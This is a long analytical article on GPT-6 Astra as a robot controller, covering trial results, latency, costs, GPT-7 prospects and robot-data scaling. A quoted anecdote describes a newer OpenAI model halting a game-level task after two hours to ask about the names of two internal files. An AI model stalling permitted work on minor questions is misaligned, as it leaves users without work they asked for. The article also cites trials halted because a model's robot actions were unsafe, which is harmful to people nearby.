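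*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up whichever of three objects was named and put it in the correct one of two containers. With the first method, the model wrote an ordinary control program in advance to detect the objects and plan the arm's path. With the second, the model looked at camera images as the robot worked and chose the movements itself.

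On the same 20 scenes, the program succeeded 30% of the time and the model 90%. The program failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because its rules did not cover them. The program took only a couple of evenings to build, where engineers used to need months. A third method, in which the model chose from prepared movements based on text descriptions, succeeded in only 25% of trials on an easier version of the test. GPT-6 Astra evidently does much better when it can see the scene and adjust as it goes, at least for simple pick-and-place work.

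### Eight robots without demonstrations

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the broadest set of physical trials. The team connected the model to eight robots, from single arms to a Unitree G1. They gave it no demonstrations, but they did provide written descriptions of most of the robots and, for some, advice about the task. Trials normally lasted up to 60 minutes. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged success from the physical result rather than the model's own report.

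| Robot | Task | Successes | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka 3 arm | Stack two blocks in a box | 6 of 6 | 7–11 min |
| Franka Panda arm | Stack rolls of tape | 3 of 3 | 10 min |
| PiPER arm | Nest containers in a bowl | 3 of 3 | 15–24 min |
| Franka 3 arm | Fold a garment | 2 of 4 | 10–15 min |
| Franka Panda arm | Fold a towel or cloth | 3 of 4 | 9–196 min |
| PiPER arm | Fold clothes | 3 of 3 | 32–60 min |
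| All three arms | Insert a plug into a socket | 0 of 11 | 7–37 min |
| Wheeled Galaxea R1 Pro | Find a washing machine and press a button | 2 of 2 | 41–52 min |
| Wheeled Galaxea R1 Pro | Collect flowers in a basket | 0 of 2 | 60 min |
| Wheeled AgileX Tracer | Navigate and search | 9 of 23 | 0.2–8.3 min |
| Unitree G1 | Pick up a plush toy and drop it on the table | 2 of 3 | 75 and 88 min (successes) |
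| Unitree G1 | Walk to a table and stop | 3 of 3 | 8–13 min |

The team reports 17 successes in 18 trials of simple pick-and-place work across its robots. The three single arms succeeded in all 12 of their trials. GPT-6 Astra also adapted when something moved. After the PiPER arm bumped the receiving bowl out of place, for example, the model detected the change, raised the container and lined it up again.

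The cloth results are harder to interpret because the team had no common standard for a good fold. On the PiPER, a wrinkled packet with uneven edges counted as a success if it was smaller and layered. The team also left out two earlier PiPER runs in which the model received incomplete instructions. One of the Panda's successes took more than three hours.

None of the 11 attempts to insert a plug succeeded, which makes a true success rate above about 26% unlikely. The arm sometimes held the plug at an angle that made insertion impossible, and the plug could also block the camera's view of the socket. In one trial the model made 117 tool calls, used 10.6 million tokens and sensibly stopped when further pushing produced less and less movement. It then pulled back 2.2 mm and reported that it could not verify the insertion.

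A sense of touch might help. A Tsinghua University team gave GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and converted the gripper's touch signals into images, Huxiu reports. Average success on the UniVTAC benchmark rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%. Success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%, because the touch images showed which way the key was stuck. Pulling out a key is easier than finding a socket, but both depend on forces that a camera can't show.

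Some of the successes in the eight-robot study are weaker than they appear in the table. On the Galaxea, the model found the washing machine and pressed the "Warm" button in both trials, which met the team's criterion for success. But the wash cycle did not start either time, partly because the machine also requires someone to press "Start" shortly afterwards.

The team also reports 14 successes in 14 runs on a two-armed robot, including sorting batteries, folding a T-shirt and building a pyramid of rolled towels. The results are impressive because nobody had programmed the arms to work together. But the runs were demonstrations, and the team tried most tasks only once, so they show that the robot can do these tasks but not how reliably.

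The navigation result, 9 of 23 (39%), is lower than the 78% and 92% GPT-6 Astra achieved following routes in simulation. Poor equipment explains part of the gap. The AgileX robot had one forward-facing camera and no map or collision detection, and it estimated its position from its own speed commands. But some failures involved the model's judgement. When told to pass a chair on the left, it kept checking which side it was on and made little progress. In other trials it reached the goal area and then lost track of having done so. After a collision it almost never planned a way out.

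In all three walks, the G1 stopped without touching the table. In one, the model shortened its forward commands from 0.8 seconds to 0.15 as the robot approached, reducing each move from about 12 cm to 2 cm at the fixed walking speed. The robot stopped an estimated 15 to 20 cm away instead of the instructed 10 cm or so because it also had to avoid contact.

The G1's arms were less accurate. In one of the successful toy trials, all 26 arm movements stopped short of their target or ran out of time. The median error was about 4 degrees, enough to put a hand 40 cm from the joint nearly 3 cm off target. GPT-6 Astra detected the errors and compensated well enough to pick up a soft toy, but a 3 cm error would be far too large for inserting a plug. In the failed trial, the toy fell off the table and the robot couldn't reach it because the team had locked its legs and waist.

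### Camera views and written grasps

The team concluded that success depended heavily on what the cameras could see, as in the test with the flower and the vase. A manufacturer could give a single arm a better view by adding cameras. This is probably easier than improving the model, but each extra camera adds images for the model to process.

On a Tianji robot with two five-fingered hands, GPT-6 Astra picked up a toy only after the team gave it grasp scripts written by a person. The team had first asked the model to write its own grasping code. It failed in all three one-hour attempts, and in a fourth for which a person had given it a hint. With the scripts, which specified how the hand should close, it succeeded in all three trials, in 9 to 26 minutes.

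This help could be compatible with Wang's criterion if each script covers enough objects, since a manufacturer could write the scripts once and install them in every robot. With a human-written script for a bottle, the model succeeded in one of three trials, and only after a person gave it feedback. If every common shape needed its own script and some coaching, the robot would still need much of the preparation that Wang hopes to avoid.

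Advice in words had a similar effect on the PiPER arm. Unless the instructions named other places to hold a cup, the model kept trying to grasp the handle, even when the arm could barely reach it. Xu Huazhe, a robotics founder who also teaches at Tsinghua, told Huxiu about a more resourceful attempt. His team split the end of a flower stem so that it would not fit into a vase, and GPT-6 Astra pinched the two halves together before inserting it. One model could plausibly do both, because finding a good solution in one case doesn't mean it will look for alternatives in the next.

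### Collisions and overheating

In simulation, extra steps let the model correct many of its mistakes, but it had fewer chances to recover on real robots. When the Franka 3's gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth, the arm detected the force and shut down to prevent damage. A first failed attempt to insert the plug usually caused the same kind of shutdown. GPT-6 Astra could not restart a robot after such a fault, so the trial normally ended there.

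Motors also heat up when they work for long periods. Both flower-collecting runs on the Galaxea ended when its torso overheated, with one flower out of eight in the basket. On the Tianji, finger joints stalled under load until the hand reached 62 °C, a limit the model itself had set, and the attempt stopped. The model couldn't directly measure how much its commands strained the joints. Better cooling would help, and so would finishing the job in a minute instead of an hour.

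Keeping robots safe requires supervision, which adds to their cost. An operator approved every movement of the Panda arm before the robot carried it out. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also cites an earlier team that had to halt real-robot trials because the model's actions were unsafe. A company can accept constant supervision in a laboratory, but a household robot would save no work if it needed a trained person beside it.

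### How long a decision takes

NVIDIA measured an average of 18.56 seconds per decision when GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly, according to Huxiu. On the real G1, the median was 24.84 seconds over 108 calls to the model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* gives an average of 39.86 seconds for its simulated walking test. The times differ because the decisions involved different amounts of information and reasoning.

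Xu attributes the delay to the model's long internal reasoning, which takes about the same time for simple and complex tasks. Part of the delay also came from the testers' choice to favour success over speed. They ran the G1 trials at the highest reasoning effort, which lets the model compute for longer before it answers.

In the faster of its two successful toy trials, the G1 spent about 67 of 75 minutes waiting for the model. A model ten times as fast would have cut the trial to about 14 minutes, and an instant one to 7 or 8. Taking pictures took up much of the remaining time. A person needs a few seconds to pick up a toy and drop it, so the rest of the system also has to become much faster.

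In the best-known example of slowness, putting a pen in its holder took more than four hours and cost $55. Huxiu attributes the example to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, but the study's real two-armed robot put pens in a holder in 11 to 14 minutes. The four-hour figure therefore probably comes from simulation, where RoboDojo trials with extra steps averaged more than three hours. It fairly illustrates how long the model may keep trying, but not how long the task typically takes on a real robot.

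### What a completed task costs

The average cost of a completed task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Toropov reports about $5 per attempt on the real two-armed robot, so at a 90% success rate each correctly placed object costs about $5.60. A worker who earns $20 an hour and needs ten seconds per object would cost about 6 cents per object.

Harder tasks cost much more. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose model on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots, finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. That is roughly 3 minutes and $12 per attempt, so most of the expense comes from failed attempts.

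| Test | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toropov, picking a named object (real) | $5 | 90% | $5.60 |
| Playground, hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks (real) | about $12 | about 10% | $115 |
| Galbot, direct control on RoboDojo (simulated) | about $23 | 26% | about $87 |
| Galbot, hybrid control on RoboDojo (simulated) | about $12 | 48% | about $26 |

Galbot published token counts but not dollar costs, so the table converts them with a rule of thumb from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, that a million tokens cost about a dollar because nearly all of them repeat earlier input, for which OpenAI charges less. The true cost may be higher, since an attempt in an NVIDIA test of hybrid control used about 11 million tokens and cost $17.72, or about $1.60 per million. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the robot, the electricity and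 the person holding the emergency stop.

Artificial Analysis had models control physical robot arms in its laboratory in October, before it built its simulated G1 test. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* lists that work among several evaluations that found unreliable performance, long execution times and high costs, so these problems are not limited to one team's software.

### A kitchen that doesn't pause

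When a simulator pauses while the model decides what to do, a decision that takes 20 seconds is as good as an instant one. In a real kitchen, an egg in the pan keeps cooking during those 20 seconds, so the model's last picture is out of date before the robot moves.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated AgiBot G2 robot in an apartment. The team asked for ordinary help, such as breakfast, without showing the model how to do it. The simulation's clock kept running while the model computed, and the robot carried on with its previous command in the meantime.

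In one episode, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg through the robot's head camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, and the robot then had to carry it out. The burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred. In a paused simulator, the same decision would have come much closer to saving it.

The robot left the refrigerator open for a different reason. It had opened the door to put away milk, then started carrying fruit, and the model stopped tracking the door. A faster model would have moved the fruit sooner but could still have left the door open.

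At the sink, the model kept pushing the tap's handle when it needed to turn it. The drain was closed, so the sink overflowed down the cabinet and across the floor. The misunderstanding caused damage because the water kept running while the model tried to turn it off. A faster model could have made more attempts before the sink overflowed, but it would still have had to turn the handle to stop the water.

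The team also describes a failure that had little to do with time. The robot held the refrigerator open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go of the handle to reach in, the door swung shut. The robot needed to move its base first, but the model planned only for the gripper and the handle.

These few selected episodes can't show how often such accidents would happen, but they do show that the robots' slowness and other weaknesses make each other worse. A robot that makes mistakes needs time to correct them, and in a home a lit burner or running tap may cause damage before the robot finishes.

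### Ways to make it faster and cheaper

Fast controllers below the model already solve part of the speed problem. One experimenter did without them and asked GPT-6 Astra for a simulated robot dog's joint positions 50 times per simulated second. According to Huxiu, 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. In real time, each call would have to finish in 0.02 seconds, roughly a thousandth of the delay NVIDIA measured.

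Such controllers don't help when the next step requires judgement. The robot could have saved the egg if the model had given fast software a rule in advance, such as turning off the burner as soon as the egg set. The robot would still need software that can detect when an egg has set, and the model would have to supply rules in advance for everything else that might go wrong.

Developers can also consult the model less often, as when GPT-6 Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time on RoboDojo. Under direct control, shortening the model's record of the task cut token use by a similar share, from an average of 2.56 million per trial to 0.86 million. The team kept only the latest four exchanges in full and summarized the rest briefly. Success rose from 15.6% to 21.1%, though that difference could be due to chance.

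These savings bring a risk on real hardware, because a robot that makes four movements before its next check can do more damage if the first one goes wrong. Longer sequences without a check are therefore safer in empty space than in the last few millimetres.

Less reasoning per decision might be enough for easy tasks. The best earlier result on LIBERO-PRO came from a system that used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and it was only about six percentage points below the later study's result at maximum effort. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it suggests that a robot could use the most reasoning only on steps that need it.

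Researchers disagree about whether smaller models will remain necessary. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks GPT-6 Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is much too large to run on a robot, which would need a local model if its internet connection failed.

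Developers are already shrinking robot models. Multiverse Computing made versions of π0.5 that are 60% smaller and run on a small onboard computer with 8 GB of memory, which was too little for the original, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. One of them scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, against 20.5% for the original. But π0.5 is a specialised model, and shrinking it doesn't add the general knowledge that made GPT-6 Astra interesting. Other researchers are using distillation, which trains a compact model to imitate a large model's control of a robot. This could preserve more of the large model's judgement, but the compact model may do worse in situations its training didn't cover.

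Costs will also fall if robots fail less often. Playground projects that if progress continues for another year at its pace since September, the best model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. The projection assumes no cheaper tokens or faster computing. The cost per completed task would fall because nearly every attempt would succeed. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks, at roughly 12 minutes and $46 each.

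## Whether GPT-7 and automated training could close the gaps

Playground's two projections for the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks differ only in the pace of progress they assume, and Wang is counting on the faster pace. He reasons that the next generation might close the gaps because GPT-6 Astra controls robots surprisingly well for a model that OpenAI did not present as a robot model, and because very large AI updates arrive every month or two. He also hopes to have AI agents train robots, which could bring progress even if GPT-7 is less capable than he expects.

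### Where GPT-6 Astra's skill came from

The inference is strongest if the skill with robots was a by-product of general progress, because then it should keep growing whether or not anyone works on it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), fits this reading, since its benchmark tables cover computer use, coding, science and cybersecurity but no robot test.

OpenAI may still have had robots in mind. According to a survey by the bank Nomura, cited in 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026), OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of robot data in the year to August or September 2026, about 70% of the American supply. 定焦One calls this data the source of GPT-6 Astra's skill but offers no evidence that it went into the model. The model's knowledge ends in April 2026, according to Pluralsight's *GPT-7* (2026), so its main training run probably did not include the data OpenAI bought that summer.

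Models from other companies also improved, which suggests that robot data isn't the whole explanation. 未尽研究 reports that Anthropic found a marked jump on robot tasks starting with Opus 4.5, its model from late 2025, and that it regards the skill as spillover that needs no special training. In October Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, said that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was slightly better than GPT-6 Astra in his team's system. But the model writes control programs in that system, so the result may mostly reflect coding skill.

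"General progress" is also too vague to explain what happened. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The first three rows come from OpenAI, and the last comes from RoboCurve's trials with real robot arms. OpenAI used a modified version of the design test when it tested Fable.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
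| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | 83.3% | 95.9% | 84.3% |
| Finding items on a screen (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 76.9% | 92.7% | – |
| Putting a red block in a bowl | – | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher than its predecessor on the general index and clearly lower than Fable 5.1. It stood out at design and at finding things on a screen, both of which require exact positions. Pointing at the right spot in a screenshot is much like choosing where a gripper should go, so OpenAI's work on computer use may have helped robots by accident.

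The pattern held in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks (Willison, 2026) but clearly beat it on the simulated Unitree G1. A model's general ranking is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with a robot. GPT-7 could be much better at mathematics but only a little better at kitchen tasks, unless OpenAI also improves its spatial skills.

### What is known about GPT-7

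OpenAI had not announced, previewed or named a GPT-7 by 10 September, according to Pluralsight, a company that sells technology training. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke only of the "next class of models", according to *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency PTI published in Deccan Chronicle. He called these models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and made a broad prediction, which did not address robots, that progress would keep accelerating through 2027.

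GPT-7's release date is therefore a guess based on past releases. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 about 29 months after that, and GPT-6 after another 13. Pluralsight expects GPT-7 in the second half of 2027 and thinks the second quarter of that year is the earliest plausible date. An August rumour that OpenAI had finished the first training stage of a much larger model called "Bel" originated with one anonymous account on X.

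If the 13-month gap repeats, GPT-7 will arrive in October 2027, just as Wang's window opens. Robot makers would then have a year to adapt it before the window closes, which is reasonable given that Unitree had GPT-6 Astra running on its robots within weeks. But they would have at most three months to fulfill his November statement that the breakthrough will most likely come in 2027.

The model's version number matters less than the headlines implied. OpenAI releases an intermediate version every six to ten weeks, so it could deliver much of the improvement under names such as GPT-6.3 before GPT-7. Other companies are also moving into robotics. 定焦One reports that Anthropic and the Chinese company Kimi are recruiting for it, and DeepSeek is considering whether to build its own team or invest in others.

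### OpenAI's own robots

OpenAI closed its first robotics team five or six years ago and invested in specialist companies instead. It set up a humanoid laboratory in San Francisco in early 2025 and began collecting data there on a large scale, according to 未尽研究. In June 2026 Altman announced a team called OpenAI Robotics and advertised for engineers in hardware, operations, systems and machine learning.

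Altman confirmed in October that OpenAI is building a humanoid, and promised a "cool" demonstration in 2027. He said the robot's "brain" was harder to make than its body, according to Parvez (2026) in Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*. *ChatGPT מקבל גוף*, from the Israeli news site ynet (2026), describes the plan as a first prototype in 2027 that would start in factories and data centres and perhaps move into homes later.

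This makes it more likely that GPT-7 will be good at controlling robots, since OpenAI now has its own reason to want that. It also weakens the idea that a generally intelligent model would need no separate training to control robots, because a company that believed this would have little need for a laboratory and millions of hours of recordings. The plan starts with a less ambitious goal than Wang's criterion, because a robot can do well in a data centre without being able to cope with an unfamiliar home. OpenAI will also have less incentive to make its models work well on Unitree's robots once it sells a competing one.

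### How fast general models are improving

Wang's "every month or two" roughly matches how often a new model takes the lead. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Nine successive models set the record on it between 31 March 2025 and 5 March 2026, about one every six weeks, and the best score rose from 144.6 to 158.6. "Very large" describes the gains less accurately. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, while Gemini 3 Pro added almost 3 points six weeks later. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of Epoch AI's analysis as in the two years before.

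OpenAI published a different measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues that the best way to follow AI progress is to track how well models predict text they have not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The lower the probability it gave to "chocolate", the worse its score. Over a long text with *N* words or word fragments, the score is

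loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th fragment. This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%.

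Pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the research organization METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to OpenAI's next window takes about five to six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

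This is the best support for Wang's short timeline, although nine months is a short period for projecting another year ahead. The change also extends beyond one release. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its calculation, and Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in this kind of training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### Why better prediction may not mean a better grip

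These figures are based on OpenAI's own computer code. A model that predicts this code better has probably learned more about programming and logical structure, and perhaps about much else. Raschka is fascinated by how well the measure tracks perceived performance in practice, but stresses that it doesn't measure success at tasks. It also leaves out what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra relies heavily on such reasoning to control robots.

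Contact is where the connection is weakest. When a robot pushes a plug against a socket, an arm under position control behaves roughly like a spring, so the force is

*F* = *k* × *d*,

where *d* is how far the target position lies beyond the point where the plug is stuck, and *k* is the stiffness of the arm. With a soft setting of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 3 mm too deep produces 3 newtons, a light push. With a stiff setting of 50,000 it produces 150 newtons, about the weight of a 15 kg suitcase. The camera image can look almost the same in both cases.

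A better text predictor can apply this formula perfectly and still be unable to determine what the plug is doing, because it has no measurement of the force. It needs a force sensor, experience of what the readings mean, and a controller that can react within milliseconds. The touch images in the Tsinghua experiment met the first need and raised the success rate considerably without a new model. This is encouraging for general-purpose models, which could evidently use the information, but GPT-7 cannot supply sensors that the robot lacks.

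### Which gaps a stronger model could close

GPT-7 is most likely to narrow the gap in scene understanding. Xu Huazhe, the robotics founder who tested GPT-6 Astra with a split flower stem, said that earlier models could bring an arm near its target but then made useless movements. GPT-6 Astra could pick up a chopstick lying flat on a table, turn it and hand it over, according to 澎湃新闻's *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (2026). If GPT-7 improves as much again at judging positions, it should less often confuse a mug in front of a peg with a mug on a peg.

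The evidence on precise contact is mixed. In September Xu said that GPT-6 Astra could not yet stack boxes, fold clothes or push things around with chopsticks. Within weeks, other researchers used the same model, with better software and a lot of patience, to stack blocks and fold clothes on real robots. So some of the model's apparent limits came from the early tests. But the model never got the plug into the socket, and in November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still could not get laundry into a simulated washing machine.

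Speed is harder to improve, because stronger models are often larger and slower. However, GPT-6 Astra needed 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks on a computer, according to OpenAI, and customers can pay double for up to twice the speed. Even if GPT-7 halved the 18.56 seconds that NVIDIA measured per robot decision, it would still need about nine seconds. Matching π0.5, which needs a few hundredths of a second, would take more than eight successive halvings. GPT-7 will therefore almost certainly need fast software beneath it, as GPT-6 Astra does.

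*王兴兴预言GPT-7将打穿具身，我们感受到焦虑在蔓延* (天南 and 瓦力, 2026) nonetheless treats speed as the easier problem, since engineers can train small models to imitate large ones. Robots can currently carry models with a few billion parameters, while the large models have a trillion or more. Jin Ge, who heads the robotics company 灵御智能, told 定焦One that even the leading onboard chip takes over 100 milliseconds to process one camera frame, while a data-centre chip several years old takes about 40. He would leave the robot's "brain" in the cloud.

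OpenAI's prices have so far risen, from $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol to $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A better model fails less often, but the savings from this are limited. On RoboLab-120, where direct control succeeds 66.3% of the time, perfect success would cut the cost per completed task by a third if each attempt cost the same. More elaborate ways of using the model also cost more. 定焦One reported that in NVIDIA's tests, a successful attempt cost about $1.96 with direct control and $36.40 when the model also revised its strategy based on past attempts.

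Long tasks should benefit more, because small gains compound over many stages. GPT-6 Astra's 37% on BEHAVIOR is the score expected from a task with five independent stages if each succeeds 82% of the time. Raising that rate to 95% would lift the score to 77%. Memory is also improving quickly. On a test of retrieving eight items from very long texts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. But GPT-6 Astra still lost track of an open refrigerator within minutes, so good retrieval from text doesn't guarantee that a model will recall the open door at the right moment.

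Newer models can also get stuck on minor questions. Willison quotes the software developer Theo Browne, who asked one of the new OpenAI models for a new level for a video game. Two hours later, it had stopped to ask him about the names of two internal video files. A household robot that stopped working to wait for an answer to such a question would have failed at its task, even if it could use its hands well.

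Recovery from mistakes is a more promising area. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game worlds whose rules it has to work out by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. A robot needs a similar skill to find out by trial how an unfamiliar tap works. But a game can start again after a mistake, while many of GPT-6 Astra's real-world trials ended when an arm hit something and shut down. A stronger model would have to avoid more of these collisions.

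GPT-7 could thus make robots much better at planning, exploring and reading images, while leaving them slow, expensive and clumsy with plugs. Whether they would then pass the 80/80 test depends largely on which tasks count and how much time they get.

### One model or several

Roboticists disagree about how far general-purpose models will go. At IROS, a leading robotics conference, in late September, about a third of attendees expected language models to solve everything eventually. The largest group expected a division of labour, and the rest thought general-purpose models would never really master the physical world. These shares are the impression of one investor, Chen Zhe, reported by 未尽研究, and not the result of a poll.

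General models have taken over many tasks once done by specialised software. This supports the first group, which includes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich. Zhu Zheng, co-founder of the robotics company 极佳视界, similarly sees no great gap in ability that would keep language-model developers out of robotics, and thinks specialist companies have one or two years to prove themselves.

Xu describes complex physical interaction as the specialists' last stronghold. He thinks GPT-6 Astra generalizes well across language and space but less well across physics. It can identify and locate an object and work out how to approach it, but it can't necessarily predict how the object will move or deform under force. GPT-6 Astra's poor result at turning a block in a simulated hand supports his view.

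Wang Qian, who heads the robotics company 自变量, is more doubtful. He thinks intelligence from other fields is unlikely to carry over to robots by itself. He told a conference in September that OpenAI or Anthropic would also have to collect physical data, build simulations and tests, and deal with hardware, and would then be "just another embodied intelligence company". This is a good objection to the idea that robots will benefit automatically from progress elsewhere. It is weaker against the prediction about GPT-7, because OpenAI is already doing several of these things and has far more money and computing power than most robotics companies.

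Shen Yujun, chief scientist of the Ant Group robotics company Robbyant, thinks the industry overestimates model training and underestimates everything else. A working robot depends on hardware, the whole system and a business that pays for it. His objection applies more to mass use than to the 80/80 test, because a laboratory could pass the test with a fragile robot and engineers to repair it, provided the engineers didn't adjust it for the home.

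Over the next two years, it seems most likely that general-purpose and specialised models will divide the work, mainly because of speed. Han Zheng, who runs the robotics company 苏度科技, expects general-purpose models to interpret the request and break it into steps, while specialised ones handle grasping, moving and inserting. He adds that these lower-level skills must keep working when the objects and surroundings change, or even a perfect plan will fail.

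All of these founders have a financial interest in the answer. Specialist companies would lose much of their value if OpenAI's next model could do their job, while Wang Xingxing, who sells robot bodies, would gain. Hardly anyone disputes that GPT-6 Astra helps with planning, so the disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. It is about whether more data and computing power will enable robots to handle physical contact, as they enabled models to handle language.

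### How much robot data is enough

According to zhangxinyue, in August 2025 Wang wanted the industry to worry less about data and more about model architecture. By October 2026 he was stressing data from real robots. He may have changed his mind, but the two views are also compatible, because if general-purpose models now supply the missing architecture, data is the next shortage.

Sharpa's Xiang Shaoqing explained on the same panel how different kinds of data could work together, 胡 reports. Recordings of people at work first teach a robot the basics of how hands and objects behave. Simulation then cheaply produces many more examples. Finally, data from real robots corrects what the simulation got wrong, such as how much a box slips. Real-robot data is the slowest to collect, since a robot needs an hour to record an hour of it, and Unitree says it will concentrate on this kind.

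Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, tested whether adding more real-world data keeps improving a VLA. They trained LingBot-VLA on recordings of people remotely controlling nine types of two-armed robot. As they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, the success rate on real robots rose consistently and showed no sign of levelling off. Shen co-wrote the paper, so his scepticism about training doesn't come from doubting that more data helps.

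The level of success is much less encouraging than the trend. The team collected 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tabletop tasks, trained the models further on them, and tested them on four kinds of robot:

| Model | Average success on real robots | Average progress score |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, with depth information | 16.9% | 35.2% |
| LingBot-VLA, without depth information | 16.2% | 34.3% |
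| π0.5 | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| WALL-OSS | 3.9% | 10.7% |

The best model failed five times out of six, even after 20,000 hours of general training and 130 demonstrations of the task it was tested on. The same model scored about 87% on a simulated benchmark with different tasks. The real tasks were deliberately varied, and about half of their movements were not among the 100 most common in the training data. Wang's scenario is harder still, because the robot has no demonstrations from the home.

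No one knows how much more data would be enough. 定焦One reports that people in the industry commonly say a robot model as capable as GPT-3.5 was with text would need about 100 million hours of data, and that the usable stock is on the order of a million hours. Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, put the industry's stock at only about 100,000 hours in March 2026, according to *Shangtang Technology Co-founder Wang Xiaogang* (2026). His company aims for 10 million hours by the end of 2027, and he expected the ChatGPT moment in about two years.

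These figures can't all describe the same thing. If OpenAI's 10 million hours were 70% of the American supply, that supply alone came to about 14 million hours. Most likely, the larger figures include raw first-person video of people doing chores, and the smaller ones include only cleaned recordings or those with a robot's movements in them.

The amounts of data are large but not impossible for a rich company to collect. If each person recorded 2,000 hours a year, 5,000 people could record 10 million hours in one year. Chinese firms list first-person video at 300 yuan an hour, so 10 million hours would cost 3 billion yuan, though buyers have sometimes paid only a few dozen yuan an hour. After GPT-6 Astra's release, one data company received more orders in two weeks than in the previous two months, including some from developers of general-purpose models.

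It is less clear whether the money would buy a solution. Going from 3,000 to 20,000 hours means doubling the data fewer than three times. Reaching 10 million hours would take nine more doublings, far beyond anything Wu and colleagues measured. More hours of the same simple pick-ups would probably add little, and 定焦One notes that much of the existing data is repetitive. Wang Jian, the Alibaba cloud founder who shared the stage in Shanghai, pointed to another source and asked manufacturers to open the "drawers" where they lock up their industrial data.

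### Letting AI agents train the robots

The second route is to automate the training of robot models. Wang told the Shanghai audience that language-model training was already highly automated, and that the leading companies might roughly achieve self-evolution, meaning AI that improves itself, this year or next. Robotics was still primitive by comparison, because human engineers train and debug the models. He thinks AI could write the code, run the training and load the trained model onto the robot, while people score the robot's performance. People would have less and less to do as the system gained experience.

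For a task such as loading a dishwasher, the loop could work like this:

1. A person describes the task and what counts as success, for example that every plate stands in the rack unbroken.
2. An AI agent builds a simulated kitchen from photographs or scans of real ones, then makes thousands of variants with other plates, lighting and layouts.
3. The agent writes the training program, including a formula that rewards the robot for progress.
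4. The simulated robot practises in many copies of the kitchen at once, and a policy takes shape that turns camera images into movements.
5. The agent examines the failures, looks for a cause and changes the program, the reward or the simulation.
6. A real robot tries the policy within safety limits, and people score the results.
7. The agent compares the real trials with the simulated ones. If plates slip more in reality, it lowers the friction in the simulation and starts the next round.

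Several parts of this already exist. NVIDIA's ASPIRE automates the writing and repair of control programs, and GPT-6 Astra can build the kind of 3D scene that the second step requires. OpenAI showed models Astra had made of a house, a car transmission and a video-game world, and Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulations and training data. Shi Ye, a 3D vision researcher at ShanghaiTech University, said some 3D tasks that used to take years of specialist training may now need only GPT-6 and a few tools.

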